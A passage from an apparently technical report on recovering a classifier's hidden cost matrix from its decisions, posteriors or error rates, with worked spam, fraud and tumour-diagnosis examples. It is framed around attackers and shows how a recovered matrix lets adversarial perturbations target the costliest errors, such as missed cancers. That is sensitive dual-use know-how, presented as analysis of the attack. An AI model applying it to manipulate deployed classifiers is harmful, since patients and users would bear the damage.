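Sometimes no single threshold separates the noes from the yeses, possibly because the costs vary from case to case. In an example of Elkan's, refusing a legitimate card payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2%. The bank should then refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud is at least about 40%, but a $1,000 payment if it is at least about 4% (author's calculation). Laidlaw and Russell handle varying costs by splitting the decisions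 into groups and estimating c for each group. They were interested in fairness, for example whether a doctor applies different thresholds to patients with and without insurance. An attacker could use the same method by grouping payments by size.

Another possible reason is that the classifier uses less information than the observer has. Suppose a filter reads only subject lines, and a message has a 60% chance of being spam judging by its subject but 99% judging by the whole text. The filter lets it through. An observer who used the 99% would conclude that blocking a legitimate message costs at least 99 times as much as missing a spam message. But the filter used the 60%, so the observer should conclude only that it costs at least 1.5 times as much (author's example).

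Laidlaw and Russell model this as a decision maker who picks the best rule from a limited set (a hypothesis class). For example, a hurried doctor might consider only rules based on blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows the class, the problem hardly changes. For each case, the observer replaces q with the value of c at which the best rule in the class would switch its answer. When the class contains all the rules that use certain features, this value is the probability of yes given those features. The bound on m stays the same, except that p_c now measures how often the new value falls near c.

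This result assumes that raising c can turn yeses into noes but never noes into yeses. The linear model described earlier can violate this assumption because its best slope depends on the costs, and changing the slope may change answers in both directions. According to *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning*, when a model can't represent the true posterior, applying a threshold to its usual probabilities is not optimal, and which version of the model is best depends on the cost ratio.

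If the observer doesn't know the hypothesis class, but only a family of classes that includes it, the number of decisions that guarantees success becomes

m ≥ Õ[ (α/ε + 1/ε²) · (d + log(1/δ)) / p_c ]

Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how varied the candidate rules are. The number α limits how quickly the decision maker's rule can move away from the rules in other classes as c changes. The symbol Õ omits constants and logarithms, so the formula shows how the required number of decisions grows but doesn't give an actual count. For small errors the 1/ε² term dominates, so ten times the precision takes about a hundred times as many decisions, rather than ten times as many.

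Laidlaw and Russell also prove that some problems are this hard. In one of their constructions, with δ = 0.05 and p_c = 0.01, an observer needs at least about 2,300 decisions for ε = 0.05 and about 230,000 for ε = 0.005. The corresponding minimums for an optimal decision maker are about 580 and 5,800 (author's calculations from the proofs). When the decision maker uses only a few of many available features and the observer doesn't know which, the number of decisions needed grows in proportion to the number of features in use, but only logarithmically with the number available.

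In some cases even unlimited data don't reveal c. Laidlaw and Russell describe a problem with two features that are always both positive or both negative. A decision maker who uses only the first feature and has c = 0.4 makes the same decisions as one who uses only the second and has c = 0.6, so an observer can't tell which kind of error costs more. An attacker who can send queries may be able to tell, since an input with one positive and one negative feature would show which feature the classifier uses (author's inference).

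Laidlaw and Russell prove that knowing only that a classifier is close to optimal is also not enough to identify c. When borderline cases are rare, a badly placed threshold does little harm, so very different values of c can be compatible with nearly optimal decisions. Real networks are nearly optimal at best, so the observer needs to know how a network's decisions differ from the best ones, and an estimate of the resulting loss doesn't provide that.

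### Costs or base rates

An observer who relies on a surrogate faces another ambiguity, even when the classifier is optimal. A posterior depends partly on the base rate, which is the probability a model assigns to each class before processing the input. Two models can treat the evidence in a message identically and still give it different posteriors because one uses a higher base rate for spam.

A probability can be written as odds, so 0.8 is 4 to 1. If two models differ only in their base rates, Bayes' rule implies that one model's odds for a message equal the other's multiplied by the ratio of their prior odds. Elkan proved the equivalent formula for probabilities.

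Suppose the filter's label flips when a surrogate gives a message a 0.8 probability of being spam. If both assume the same base rate, then c = 0.8 and a false positive costs four times as much as a miss. But if the filter assumes prior odds of spam that are a quarter of the surrogate's, its own odds at the flip are 1 to 1 (a posterior of 0.5), and the two errors cost the same. The table shows some of the combinations that fit the same flip, for a surrogate that expects half of all messages to be spam (author's calculation).

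| Cost of a false positive compared with a miss | Share of spam that the filter assumes |
|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 to 1 | 33% |
| 1 to 1 | 20% |
| 1 to 2 | 11% |

In the last row, a miss is the more expensive error, so the flip doesn't even show which error costs more.

Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, a paper on evaluating classifiers, give the general form. If correct answers cost nothing, the best trade-off between the two kinds of error depends on

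p(no) · C(yes,no) / ( p(yes) · C(no,yes) )

where p(yes) and p(no) are the base rates. Doubling the cost of a false positive has the same effect as doubling the prior odds of no. (The same formula lets an observer derive bounds from published error rates, but again only on the combination of costs and base rates.)

Large differences in base rates are easy to find. Drummond and Holte distinguish between the share of positive examples in the training data, the test data and actual use. In a widely used dataset for finding splice sites in DNA, half the examples are positive, while in real DNA the ratio of positives to negatives is about 1 to 20. Suppose an attacker trains a surrogate on the dataset, and the defender uses the real base rate with equal costs. The surrogate's probability of a positive will be about 95% at the point where the defender's decision flips, and an attacker who ignores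 base rates will wrongly infer a cost ratio of 20 to 1 (author's calculation).

Seeing the defender's own posteriors would help if the defender applies costs only at the final step and hasn't shifted the threshold to mislead observers. In that case, a filter that changes its decision at a posterior of 50% has equal costs, and one that changes at 80% has a 4 to 1 ratio. The posteriors don't reveal the ratio if the costs went into the training data instead. Elkan shows that an engineer who wants a threshold of 0.8 can keep the usual 0.5 and multiply the number of negative training examples by four. The model then behaves as though legitimate mail were four times as common, and an observer can't tell from its outputs whether the engineer was adjusting for costs or for base rates.

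Many attackers don't need to tell the two apart. To get a message through, a spammer only has to change it until the surrogate gives it a probability below 0.8, whatever the reason the decision flips there. With two classes, even the maxi-min attack needs nothing more, because a fully successful one ends exactly where the decision flips (author's derivation).

An attacker who wants to do the most harm does need to know the costs themselves. Suppose the attacker can change the filter's decision on 100 messages and must choose between blocking legitimate ones and letting spam through. If a false positive costs 4 and a miss costs 1, blocking legitimate mail does 400 units of damage and letting spam through does 100. If a false positive costs 1 and a miss costs 2, the figures are 100 and 200. Both cost ratios fit a flip at 0.8, so the attacker would need outside evidence to choose, such as an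 estimate of how much of the defender's mail is spam.

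## Three classes: recovering a whole matrix and using it

A minimum-cost classifier's decisions depend on a single number when there are two classes and on five when there are three. An observer who knows the exact posteriors can usually recover all five. In the tumour matrix from earlier, class 1 is benign type 1, class 2 is benign type 2 and class 3 is malignant. Confusing the two benign types costs 1 (entries C(1,2) and C(2,1)), a false alarm costs 3 (C(3,1) and C(3,2)), and a miss costs 10 (C(1,3) and C(2,3)).

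Hartnett and colleagues represent a three-class posterior as a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one class, and the centre for equal probabilities. The cost matrix divides the triangle into straight-edged cells, one for each prediction. If all mistakes cost the same, each cell covers a third of the triangle. With the tumour matrix, the malignant cell covers 8/13 of it, or about 62% (author's calculation).

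### What each label rules out

Suppose an observer sees a posterior p and the label A. Under the minimum-cost rule, predicting A had an expected cost no higher than predicting any other class B, so for every B

Σ_j [C(A,j) − C(B,j)] · p_j ≤ 0

The observer knows the probabilities p_j, so this is a linear inequality on rows A and B of the matrix. With K classes, each label gives K − 1 such inequalities. For example, the minimum-cost rule predicted malignant for the image with a posterior of 60%, 15% and 25%. If correct answers cost nothing, that label implies

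0.60 · C(3,1) + 0.15 · C(3,2) ≤ 0.15 · C(1,2) + 0.25 · C(1,3)

0.60 · C(3,1) + 0.15 · C(3,2) ≤ 0.60 · C(2,1) + 0.25 · C(2,3)

If all mistakes cost the same, the upper inequality becomes 0.75 ≤ 0.40, which is false, so this one label rules out equal costs. Each further label adds two inequalities, and the set of matrices that satisfy all of them shrinks. When a posterior lies on a boundary, two predictions tie and the inequality between them becomes an equation.

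### How many numbers there are to recover

As with two classes, no number of labels can reveal the scale of the costs or any cost that depends only on the true class. O'Brien, Gupta and Gray (2008), in *Cost-sensitive Multi-class Classification from Probability Estimates*, prove this for any number of classes.

Multiplying all the costs by the same positive number multiplies every expected cost by it too, so the cheapest prediction stays the cheapest. (O'Brien and colleagues state this for any multiplier, but a negative one would reverse the order.) Adding a constant d_j to every entry in column j changes the expected cost of predicting A to

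Σ_j [C(A,j) + d_j] · p_j = Σ_j C(A,j) · p_j + Σ_j d_j · p_j

The last sum doesn't contain A, so it raises the expected cost of every prediction by the same amount.

An observer can use the column constants to set the cost of every correct answer to zero, by subtracting C(j,j) from column j. That leaves K(K − 1) entries. Their common scale is also unknowable, so at most K(K − 1) − 1 numbers are recoverable, which is 1 for two classes (the threshold c), 5 for three and 998,999 for a thousand. A simpler matrix has fewer numbers to recover. For example, the ImageNet matrix contains four different costs, so an observer who knows which classes are sensitive has only three numbers to find.

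An attacker loses little by not knowing the column constants. After the subtraction, each entry is the cost of a mistake minus the cost of the correct answer, which is the damage an attack does by causing that mistake.

### Recovering the tumour matrix from four points

Suppose an attacker has found four posteriors at which the label is about to change (the example and the derivation are the author's).

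| Posterior | Predictions that tie |
|---|---|
| (10/13, 0, 3/13) | Benign type 1 and malignant |
| (0, 10/13, 3/13) | Benign type 2 and malignant |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | Benign type 1 and benign type 2 |
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | All three |

On the boundary between predictions A and B, the sum Σ_j n_j · p_j is zero, where n is row A of the matrix minus row B. This vector n is the boundary's normal, which means that it is perpendicular to every posterior on the boundary. Two points on a boundary therefore fix the direction of its normal, and their cross product gives it. The boundary between benign type 1 and malignant contains (10/13, 0, 3/13) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Multiplying by 13 and by 5 removes the fractions, and

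(10, 0, 3) × (2, 2, 1) = (−6, −4, 20)

which points in the same direction as (−3, −2, 10). The same calculation gives (−2, −3, 10) for the boundary between benign type 2 and malignant, and (−1, 1, 0) for the one between the two benign types. A cross product can come out with either sign. The right sign makes the sum negative on the side where the classifier predicts A.

The lengths of the three normals are still unknown. Call them α, β and γ. Row 1 minus row 3, less row 2 minus row 3, must equal row 1 minus row 2, so

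α(−3, −2, 10) − β(−2, −3, 10) = γ(−1, 1, 0)

The last coordinate gives α = β, and the first then gives γ = α. Only a common scale remains, which the attacker can set to 1. The rows now satisfy

row 1 − row 3 = (−3, −2, 10)

row 2 − row 3 = (−2, −3, 10)

Because the diagonal is zero, the −3 in the upper line means C(3,1) = 3, and the 10 means C(1,3) = 10. The lower line gives C(3,2) = 3 and C(2,3) = 10 in the same way. The two entries of −2 then give C(1,2) = 3 − 2 = 1 and C(2,1) = 3 − 2 = 1, which completes the matrix.

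The four points give five equations, which is just enough. The three-way tie gives two and each of the other points gives one. The attacker doesn't have to find the three-way tie, since any five boundary points with independent equations would do. If the attacker can produce inputs with any posterior, seven queries of a halving search locate each point to within 1% of the length of the line searched, so the whole matrix takes about 35 queries. For a full matrix on a thousand classes, the same method would take about seven million.

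### Where the recovery fails

The classifier may never predict one of the classes in the observer's sample. With the tumour matrix, it predicts malignant only if the malignant probability is at least 20%. If every image in the sample is below that, the only visible boundary is the one between the two benign types. From that boundary, the observer can infer that a miss costs the same whichever benign label the tumour gets, but not what that cost is. The inequalities still limit the cost. If the classifier predicts benign type 1 for an image that is 90% benign type 1 and 10% malignant, a miss can cost at most nine times as much as a false alarm.

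The sample may also contain no inputs near one of the boundaries. Suppose the two benign types look so different that no image splits its probability between them. The observer can still find where the classifier switches from each benign type to malignant, which gives two of the five numbers, the ratios C(1,3)/C(3,1) and C(2,3)/C(3,2). But the sample doesn't determine how the costs in one ratio compare with those in the other, or what it costs to confuse the two benign types.

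Recovering the matrix can fail even if the observer sees the label for every possible posterior. Suppose that confusing the two benign types costs 3, a false alarm costs 1 and a miss still costs 10. When the posterior is split evenly between the benign types, predicting malignant now has an expected cost of 1, compared with 1.5 for predicting either benign type. A strip of malignant predictions keeps the two benign cells from touching. The table compares this matrix with another that gives every posterior the same label as this one does (author's example).

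| Entry | Matrix A | Matrix B |
|---|---|---|
| C(1,2), benign type 2 taken for type 1 | 3 | 4 |
| C(2,1), benign type 1 taken for type 2 | 3 | 5 |
| C(3,1), false alarm on benign type 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C(3,2), false alarm on benign type 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C(1,3), malignant taken for benign type 1 | 10 | 10 |
| C(2,3), malignant taken for benign type 2 | 10 | 20 |

With either matrix, the classifier predicts benign type 1 when p1 is greater than 2p2 + 10p3, benign type 2 when p2 is greater than 2p1 + 10p3, and malignant otherwise. Matrix B doubles the difference between row 2 and row 3, and any other positive factor would also leave the labels unchanged. With a factor of one half, C(2,3) would be 5, so the observer can't tell which of the two misses is worse.

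O'Brien and colleagues call the posterior where all predictions tie the equal-risk point. For most matrices, an observer can calculate it by finding the vector z for which C·z is all ones, then rescaling z so that its entries add up to 1. For the tumour matrix, the equal-risk point is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). For matrix A, the calculation gives about (0.53, 0.53, −0.05), which can't be a posterior because one entry is negative, so a maxi-min attacker has no three-way tie to aim for. With more than three classes, the observer needs enough meeting points to link all the boundaries to a common scale.

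Even a perfect recovery may not give the defender's real costs, because the defender may use a different matrix to make decisions. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that a defender with unreliable probabilities keep a cost matrix for scoring mistakes and a separate "partition matrix" for making decisions. They build the partition matrix by adding α_A − α_B to each entry C(A,B) of the cost matrix, choosing the α values that minimise the cost of mistakes on labelled examples. This moves each boundary parallel to itself. In 21 comparisons on benchmark datasets, the method improved performance by 10.8% on average when mistakes about rare classes cost more, although it made 7 of the 21 results worse.

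An observer of such a classifier recovers the partition matrix. Suppose a hospital finds that its model overstates the risk of cancer and sets α to 1 for malignant and 0 for the benign types. False alarms then appear to cost 4 and misses 9, a ratio of 2.25 instead of the true 3.33 (author's example). The observer can use the partition matrix to predict labels, but not to estimate damage.

### When the posteriors are wrong

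An attacker who uses a surrogate has only approximate posteriors. O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the effect of systematic errors with three equally likely classes and a naive Bayes classifier that receives the same feature twice. The classifier counts that evidence twice, which pushes its posteriors towards the edges of the probability triangle. This caused no mistakes when the costs were equal, but many when they were unequal.

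Counting the evidence twice squares the odds between any two of these classes. Suppose the attacker's surrogate counts it twice and the defender's model doesn't (author's example). On the triangle's edge between benign type 1 and malignant, the defender's label flips at odds of 10 to 3 against malignant. The surrogate gives odds of 100 to 9 at the same point, so the attacker concludes that a miss costs 11 times as much as a false alarm instead of 3.3 times.

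With three classes, the attacker can detect the problem. A minimum-cost rule produces straight boundaries, but squaring the odds bends the boundary between benign type 1 and malignant into a curve. If the attacker finds three points on that boundary that don't lie on a straight line, something is wrong. This test is impossible with two classes because the boundary is a single point. It also can't detect the confusion with base rates, which only rescales the columns of the matrix and keeps the boundaries straight.

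Random errors cause a different problem. They make the inequalities from different labels contradict each other, so no matrix satisfies them all. Inverse optimisation handles this by estimating the unknown parameters of an optimisation problem from chosen solutions, allowing for noise. For the minimum-cost rule, the matrix is the unknown parameter, the posterior is the context and the label is the chosen solution. The applications to cost matrices below are the author's.

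A natural approach is to calculate how much more each observed label costs than the best prediction under a candidate matrix, add up these gaps, and pick the matrix with the smallest total. Li, Wu and Mao (2025), in *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization*, point out that a matrix of all zeros is useless but gives a total of zero, because it makes every decision optimal. In one of their tests, three established methods drifted towards this solution, and forcing some of the parameters to be nonzero didn't help much.

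Li and colleagues instead add a small penalty to the decision problem, so that the predicted decision changes gradually as the parameters change. The resulting loss is convex for problems like this one, so a search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. The search improves the estimate in small steps. For example, if the current matrix predicts malignant where the defender predicted benign type 1, the update raises the costs in the malignant row and lowers those in the benign type 1 row, in proportion to the posterior.

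One of their simulations resembles classification, because the decision maker puts everything on the lowest-cost option. As the number of observed decisions rose from 50 to 1,000, the new method's total error in the estimated parameters fell from 1.30 to 0.38. The best of the three older methods had an error of 2.59 at 1,000 decisions. In another simulation, the new method reproduced the decisions with no error, yet its parameter error was 2.19 after 1,000 decisions. Each part of the decision in that problem depended only on the sign of one parameter, so the sizes of the parameters could not be recovered from the decisions. An attacker who checks a recovered matrix only by predicting new labels could likewise accept a wrong one, since matrices A and B would both predict every label correctly.

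Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference*, estimate a credible region, a set that contains the true parameters with a stated probability. Their algorithm proposes a candidate, works out the resulting decisions, and keeps or rejects the candidate depending on how well those decisions explain the data. After many rounds, the kept candidates show which values are plausible. This would tell an attacker whether the data narrow the cost of a miss to between 9 and 11 times that of a false alarm, or only to between 2 and 200 times.

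Chan and colleagues consider noise that alters a decision after someone has made it, and noise that alters the parameters beforehand. An attacker's error in the posterior fits neither exactly, but it is closer to noise in the parameters, since both distort the expected costs. Chan and colleagues prove that the estimate converges on the true parameters under certain conditions. The most important condition is that, for every wrong set of parameters, there must be cases where it leads to a different decision from the true set. Matrices A and B violate this condition because they lead to the same decision for every posterior, so the credible region would include both however many labels the attacker collected.

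### Asking about costs instead of watching decisions

Metric elicitation tries to find the same numbers by asking the person who holds them. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018) introduced it for two classes. *Multiclass Performance Metric Elicitation* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019) extended it to any number of classes, with cancer diagnosis as the motivating example. People are often poor at giving absolute ratings, so an expert instead compares two classifiers, or two tables of how often each kind of mistake happens, and says which is better. The expert's hidden scoring rule gives each kind of mistake a weight. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, so with three classes there are again five numbers to find.

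A table of mistakes for three classes lists the frequencies of six kinds of mistake, so it is a point in six-dimensional space. Unless the classes are impossible to tell apart, the tables that some classifier could produce include a sphere around the result of random guessing. If the expert's score is a weighted sum of the frequencies, the best table on the sphere lies in the direction of the weights. The algorithm finds this direction by adjusting one angle at a time, using comparisons to halve the range of possible values.

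*Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) recovered the weights almost exactly on synthetic data, using 320 comparisons by a simulated expert for three classes and 704 for four. If the weights depend only on the true class, so that all mistakes about a malignant tumour are equally bad, the numbers drop to 56 and 84. The formula that gives 320 and 704 implies about 64 million comparisons for a thousand classes (author's calculation).

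The recovered weights are less precise if the expert can't distinguish between similar tables. If the expert may answer wrongly whenever two scores differ by less than e, the error in the weights can grow in proportion to √(e/λ), where λ is the radius of the sphere.

An attacker who can only send inputs to a classifier can't ask these questions. But an organisation that chooses between two products with published error rates answers one of them in public, and each such choice gives one inequality on its costs (author's inference). Unlike labels, these choices can be interpreted without knowing the posterior, and they can reveal an owner's costs even if the owner never built them into the classifier. However, organisations make very few such choices, and they also consider other things. Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues (2025), in *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation*, extend the simpler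 version of the method to include factors such as price and speed. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) develops a related procedure for classifiers that may answer with several classes at once, to find out how cautious a user wants them to be.

### What the matrix adds to an attack

If an attacker knows nothing about the costs and runs the maxi-min attack as if they were all equal, they aim for the centre of the triangle, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Under the true matrix, the prediction with the lowest expected cost at that point is malignant, at 2.0. An attacker who knows the true matrix aims for (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), where the lowest expected cost is 2.4, or 20% higher.

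These figures understate the difference because they come from probabilities that the attacker has corrupted. The calculations from here on are the author's. The centre lies well inside the malignant cell. If the attack succeeds completely, the defender predicts malignant for every image, which costs 3 for each benign tumour and nothing for each malignant one. A malignant image that starts in the malignant cell and moves straight towards the centre never leaves the cell, so the attack can't cause a miss. With the true matrix, the attack stops where a slight push in the right direction turns a correct diagnosis into a mistake that costs 10.

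As with ImageNet, overestimating the cost of a miss could be the safer error for the attacker. With an estimate of 9, the attack ends at a malignant probability of 21.7%, and the defender predicts malignant. With an estimate of 11, it ends at 18.5%, and the defender predicts a benign type for every image, including the malignant ones.

An attacker who knows only which mistake is the worst can still choose a target, but the costs that make a missed malignancy attractive to the attacker also make it harder to cause. When all the remaining probability is on benign type 1, a defender who uses the maximum-probability rule stops predicting malignant once its probability falls below one half, while a minimum-cost defender stops only below 3/13, or about 23%. If the remaining probability is split evenly between the two benign types, the minimum-cost threshold drops to 20%, which makes the attack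 even harder.

The table shows how far an attacker has to move an image that the model classifies correctly with 90% confidence, if the other 10% is on the attacker's target class. Distances are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds between two classes. In a neural network, this equals the difference between their raw scores.

| Mistake | Cost to the defender | Shift needed, maximum-probability rule | Shift needed, minimum-cost rule |
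|---|---|---|---|
| Benign type 1 taken for type 2 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Benign type 1 taken for malignant | 3 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Malignant taken for benign type 1 | 10 | 2.2 | 3.4 |

All three mistakes are equally hard to cause against the maximum-probability rule, so the attacker should choose the one with the highest cost. The best choice against the minimum-cost rule depends on how much the attacker can change an image. If the limit is 2, an attacker who knows only that misses are the worst mistake would work on malignant images and change no labels. An attacker with the whole matrix would see that the limit is too small to cause misses and would alter benign images instead, costing the defender 3 for each one.

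This advantage depends on being able to choose which images to alter. If the attacker must use a malignant image, both wrong labels cost 10, so knowing the exact costs doesn't help the attacker choose between them. An attacker who can see the labels could also discover by trial and error that false alarms are easier to cause than misses, without recovering any costs.

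## Image networks that were never given a cost matrix

To recover the tumour matrix, the observer needed the posterior behind each label. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification*, used only a ten-by-ten table for each of 200 image networks, showing how often images of each true class received each label. They wanted to explain the networks' behaviour, not attack them. Nobody had given these ordinary networks unequal costs, but the method still produced costs for them.

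### Revealed preference and rational inattention

Economists can't observe what people want, so they infer it from what people choose, an approach called revealed preference. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, the first is presumably worth at least as much to her. In 1967 Afriat proved that a list of prices and purchases fits some consistent set of preferences exactly when a certain system of inequalities has a solution.

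A person who doesn't know all the facts may choose badly because of unusual preferences or poor information. The theory of rational inattention, which grew out of work by the economist Christopher Sims, assumes that getting information takes effort. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, reanalyse an experiment in which people saw 100 red and blue balls and had to say whether 49 or 51 were red. A correct answer earned a chance of a cash prize. People answered correctly 67% of the time when that chance was 5%, and 75% of the time when it was 95%. They seem to have looked more carefully when a correct answer gave them a better chance of the prize.

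Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy model a trained network in the same way. Its "attention" is whatever it has learned to detect in images, and the cost of attention represents how hard that is to learn. Autor and colleagues make a similar distinction between learning how to classify and choosing how to classify. The model uses a utility function U(A,B) instead of a cost matrix, where U(A,B) is the benefit of predicting class A when the true class is B. Reversing the signs of the utilities gives a cost matrix.

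### The two families of inequalities

Let P_k(A,B) be the share of test images that belong to class B and receive label A from network k. The first family of inequalities requires that, for every label A and every alternative A′,

Σ_B P_k(A,B) · U_k(A,B) ≥ Σ_B P_k(A,B) · U_k(A′,B)

Changing every A to A′ must not increase the network's total utility. This is the inequality that a single label gives when the observer knows the posterior, averaged over all images with that label. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, call this a "wholesale" switch and note that aggregate data can't test more selective ones. A network could label some obvious ships as trucks and still satisfy the inequality if enough of its other truck labels were right.

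The second family compares networks. Let V_k(j) be the highest utility, according to U_k, that anyone could get by relabelling network j's predictions wholesale. If c_k is the cost of what network k has learned, then for every pair of networks

V_k(k) − c_k ≥ V_k(j) − c_j

So network k's own utility, minus the cost of learning, must not be higher with what network j has learned than with what k has learned itself. In a separate theory paper, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) show that this condition is a special case of Afriat-type inequalities. An attacker who watches a single classifier has no second network to compare it with, so only the first family limits the utilities.

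Neither the utilities nor the learning costs are known in advance. For 20 networks and ten classes, there are 2,020 unknowns and 2,180 inequalities (calculated for this report from the paper's formulas). Inequalities usually leave a range of solutions, so the method returns a set of utility functions that explain the data equally well. As in inverse optimisation, setting every utility to zero also satisfies the inequalities, but that solution is useless.

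### Results

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy trained networks of five well-known designs (LeNet, AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet-50 and Network-in-Network) on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs split evenly among ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. They used three training schedules, which halved the step size every 20, 30 or 40 epochs (passes through the training data). Each test compared 20 networks of one design, trained for 10, 20 and so on up to 200 epochs.

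The tables average the networks' probabilities instead of counting labels. If a network gave cat photographs an average probability of 8% for "dog", the table would show 8% of cats labelled as dogs. A cost matrix applied only at the final step would therefore not have changed these tables (author's inference).

Every group of networks passed. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy measured the margin, which is the slack in the tightest inequality, adjusted for the size of the utilities. It averaged 0.0087 when each network had its own utility function, and 0.0004 in a stricter test where all 20 networks shared one. In the looser test, LeNet and AlexNet averaged about 0.0035 and the other three designs about 0.0122. (These two figures follow the paper's table; its text swaps them.)

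Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy call the margins large, but they compare them only with zero, the margin for networks whose predictions don't depend on the image. A positive margin therefore shows that the networks learned something about the images, which their accuracy already shows.

To get a single answer, they also looked for the sparsest utility function that explains the data, meaning the one with the fewest sizeable entries. In that function, mistakes have no utility, and the utility of a correct answer differs by class. The table shows two of these utilities for VGG16.

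| Step size halves every | Correct "truck" | Correct "ship" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 epochs | 170.69 | 1.43 |
| 30 epochs | 11.90 | 145.99 |
| 40 epochs | 17.09 | 20.28 |

VGG16's inferred preference between trucks and ships reverses when the step size changes, so it is unlikely to reflect anything the network's owner cares about. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy conclude from the top row that VGG16 prioritises trucks about 100 times more than ships. But ships come out 12 times more important than trucks with the next schedule, and the two are nearly equal with the last one.

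The first family allows swings this large. Suppose 90% of the images labelled "truck" are trucks and 0.5% are ships, while 90% of those labelled "ship" are ships and 0.5% are trucks (author's example). The inequalities then allow a correct "ship" to be worth anything from 1/180 to 180 times as much as a correct "truck".

Some of the published values are hard to reconcile with even these loose limits. For AlexNet with the middle schedule, a correct "dog" is worth 202.78 and a correct "cat" 1.00. The first family holds only if the images labelled "cat" include at least 203 cats for every dog after only 10 epochs of training (author's calculation). That seems implausible, because cats and dogs are among the classes that image networks confuse most often. The paper doesn't include the tables of mistakes needed to check this.

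The journal version, *Interpretable Deep Image Classification using Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Jain, 2024), argues that a single estimate of the utilities isn't useful for explaining decisions, because every member of the set explains them equally well. It also adds tests on vision transformers, a newer type of network, with 80 classes. To keep the computation manageable, Pattanayak and colleagues set the utility of every mistake to zero in most of these tests, which assumes that it doesn't matter which wrong label an image gets. The tumour matrix breaks this assumption, since the cost of calling a benign type 1 tumour malignant is three times the cost of calling it benign type 2.

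### What "exceeding 94%" measures

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy report that their model predicts the networks' performance "with accuracy exceeding 94%". They trained networks on images with 11 levels of added noise and fitted utilities to the results. They then interpolated the utilities for ten noise levels in between and used them to predict a network's accuracy on each class. The largest error for any combination of class and network design was 5.9 percentage points. The 94% figure is 100 minus that error, not the share of labels the model predicted correctly. The average error for each design was between 2.7 and 4.1 points.

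A simpler method, averaging the accuracies at the two neighbouring noise levels, might work as well without using any utilities, since accuracy probably changes smoothly with noise. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy don't report this comparison. The only alternative they mention is interpolating between the networks' weights, which they consider intractable. In any case, as with matrices A and B, good predictions don't show that the utilities are right.

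### Why a network without secret costs passes

Suppose the utility is 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every mistake. The first family then requires only that the most common true class among images labelled A is A. Caplin and colleagues make the same observation about the ball experiment, where the condition holds whenever each answer is right more often than wrong. Any reasonably accurate classifier should meet this condition.

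The networks also satisfy the second family of inequalities (author's derivation). With right-or-wrong utility, V_k(j) is network j's accuracy, so setting each network's learning cost equal to its accuracy makes both sides of every inequality zero.

They pass with no margin, but a margin is easy to create while still treating all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose one network is 80% accurate and another is 90% accurate, and a correct answer is worth 1 for the first and 2 for the second. The inequalities then require the second network's learning cost to exceed the first's by between 0.1 and 0.2. A difference of 0.15 satisfies both with 0.05 to spare. So neither a pass nor a positive margin is evidence of a hidden cost matrix.

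The test is harder to pass when the utilities are known. In an experiment on networks that detect pneumonia, Caplin and colleagues used the training loss function as the utility function instead of inferring one. The networks failed a version of the test that assumed they could choose freely among the available ways of learning, and passed only when the researchers allowed some of those ways to have hidden costs.

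### What error rates say about two classes

With two classes, the first family limits the threshold c, and the limits are easy to calculate (the calculations in this subsection are the author's). Suppose a company reports that 90% of its classifier's yes labels and 95% of its no labels are right. A false positive costs c and a miss costs 1 − c. The average yes label costs 0.10c, and changing it to no would cost 0.90(1 − c). If the company's labels are the cheaper choice, then

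0.10c ≤ 0.90(1 − c), so c ≤ 0.9

The average no label costs 0.05(1 − c), and changing it to yes would cost 0.95c, so

0.05(1 − c) ≤ 0.95c, so c ≥ 0.05

The error rates therefore place c anywhere between 0.05 and 0.9. A false positive could be up to nine times as bad as a miss, or a miss up to 19 times as bad as a false positive. More data would make the two percentages more precise but wouldn't narrow this range. A better classifier would widen it. If each label were right 99% of the time, c could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.99.

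Individual decisions are much more informative than error rates, because the observer can look at the cases close to the threshold instead of an average over all cases. Suppose posteriors are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and c is 0.5. Three quarters of the yes labels and three quarters of the no labels are then right, so error rates alone place c only between 0.25 and 0.75, even with unlimited data. An observer who knows each posterior can find c to within 0.05 using the 74 decisions or five chosen queries calculated earlier.

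An observer with only aggregate figures could infer c more accurately by estimating how the posteriors are distributed, for example with a surrogate. If they are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the classifier labels half the cases positive, c must be 0.5. But any error in the estimated distribution will shift the inferred value of c.

The limits on c also depend on the mix of cases. Suppose the company measured its 90% and 95% on a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives, but set its threshold for real use, where one case in ten is positive. In real use, only 50% of the yes labels and about 99.4% of the no labels would be right. The limits on c become 0.006 and 0.5, so a false positive can no longer be worse than a miss.

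Aggregate figures sometimes rule out equal costs. If only 30% of a screening program's alarms are correct, c is at most 0.3, which makes a miss at least 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. As with the spam filter, this holds only if the program's probabilities are calibrated.

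## Costs built in during training

The networks Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy tested had no unequal costs to find. When engineers build costs into training, an attacker who has the training data can sometimes infer their values from the finished model.

### Recovering a secret number from a finished model

Training usually means searching for the parameters θ that minimise an objective of the form

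L(θ) + λ · R(θ)

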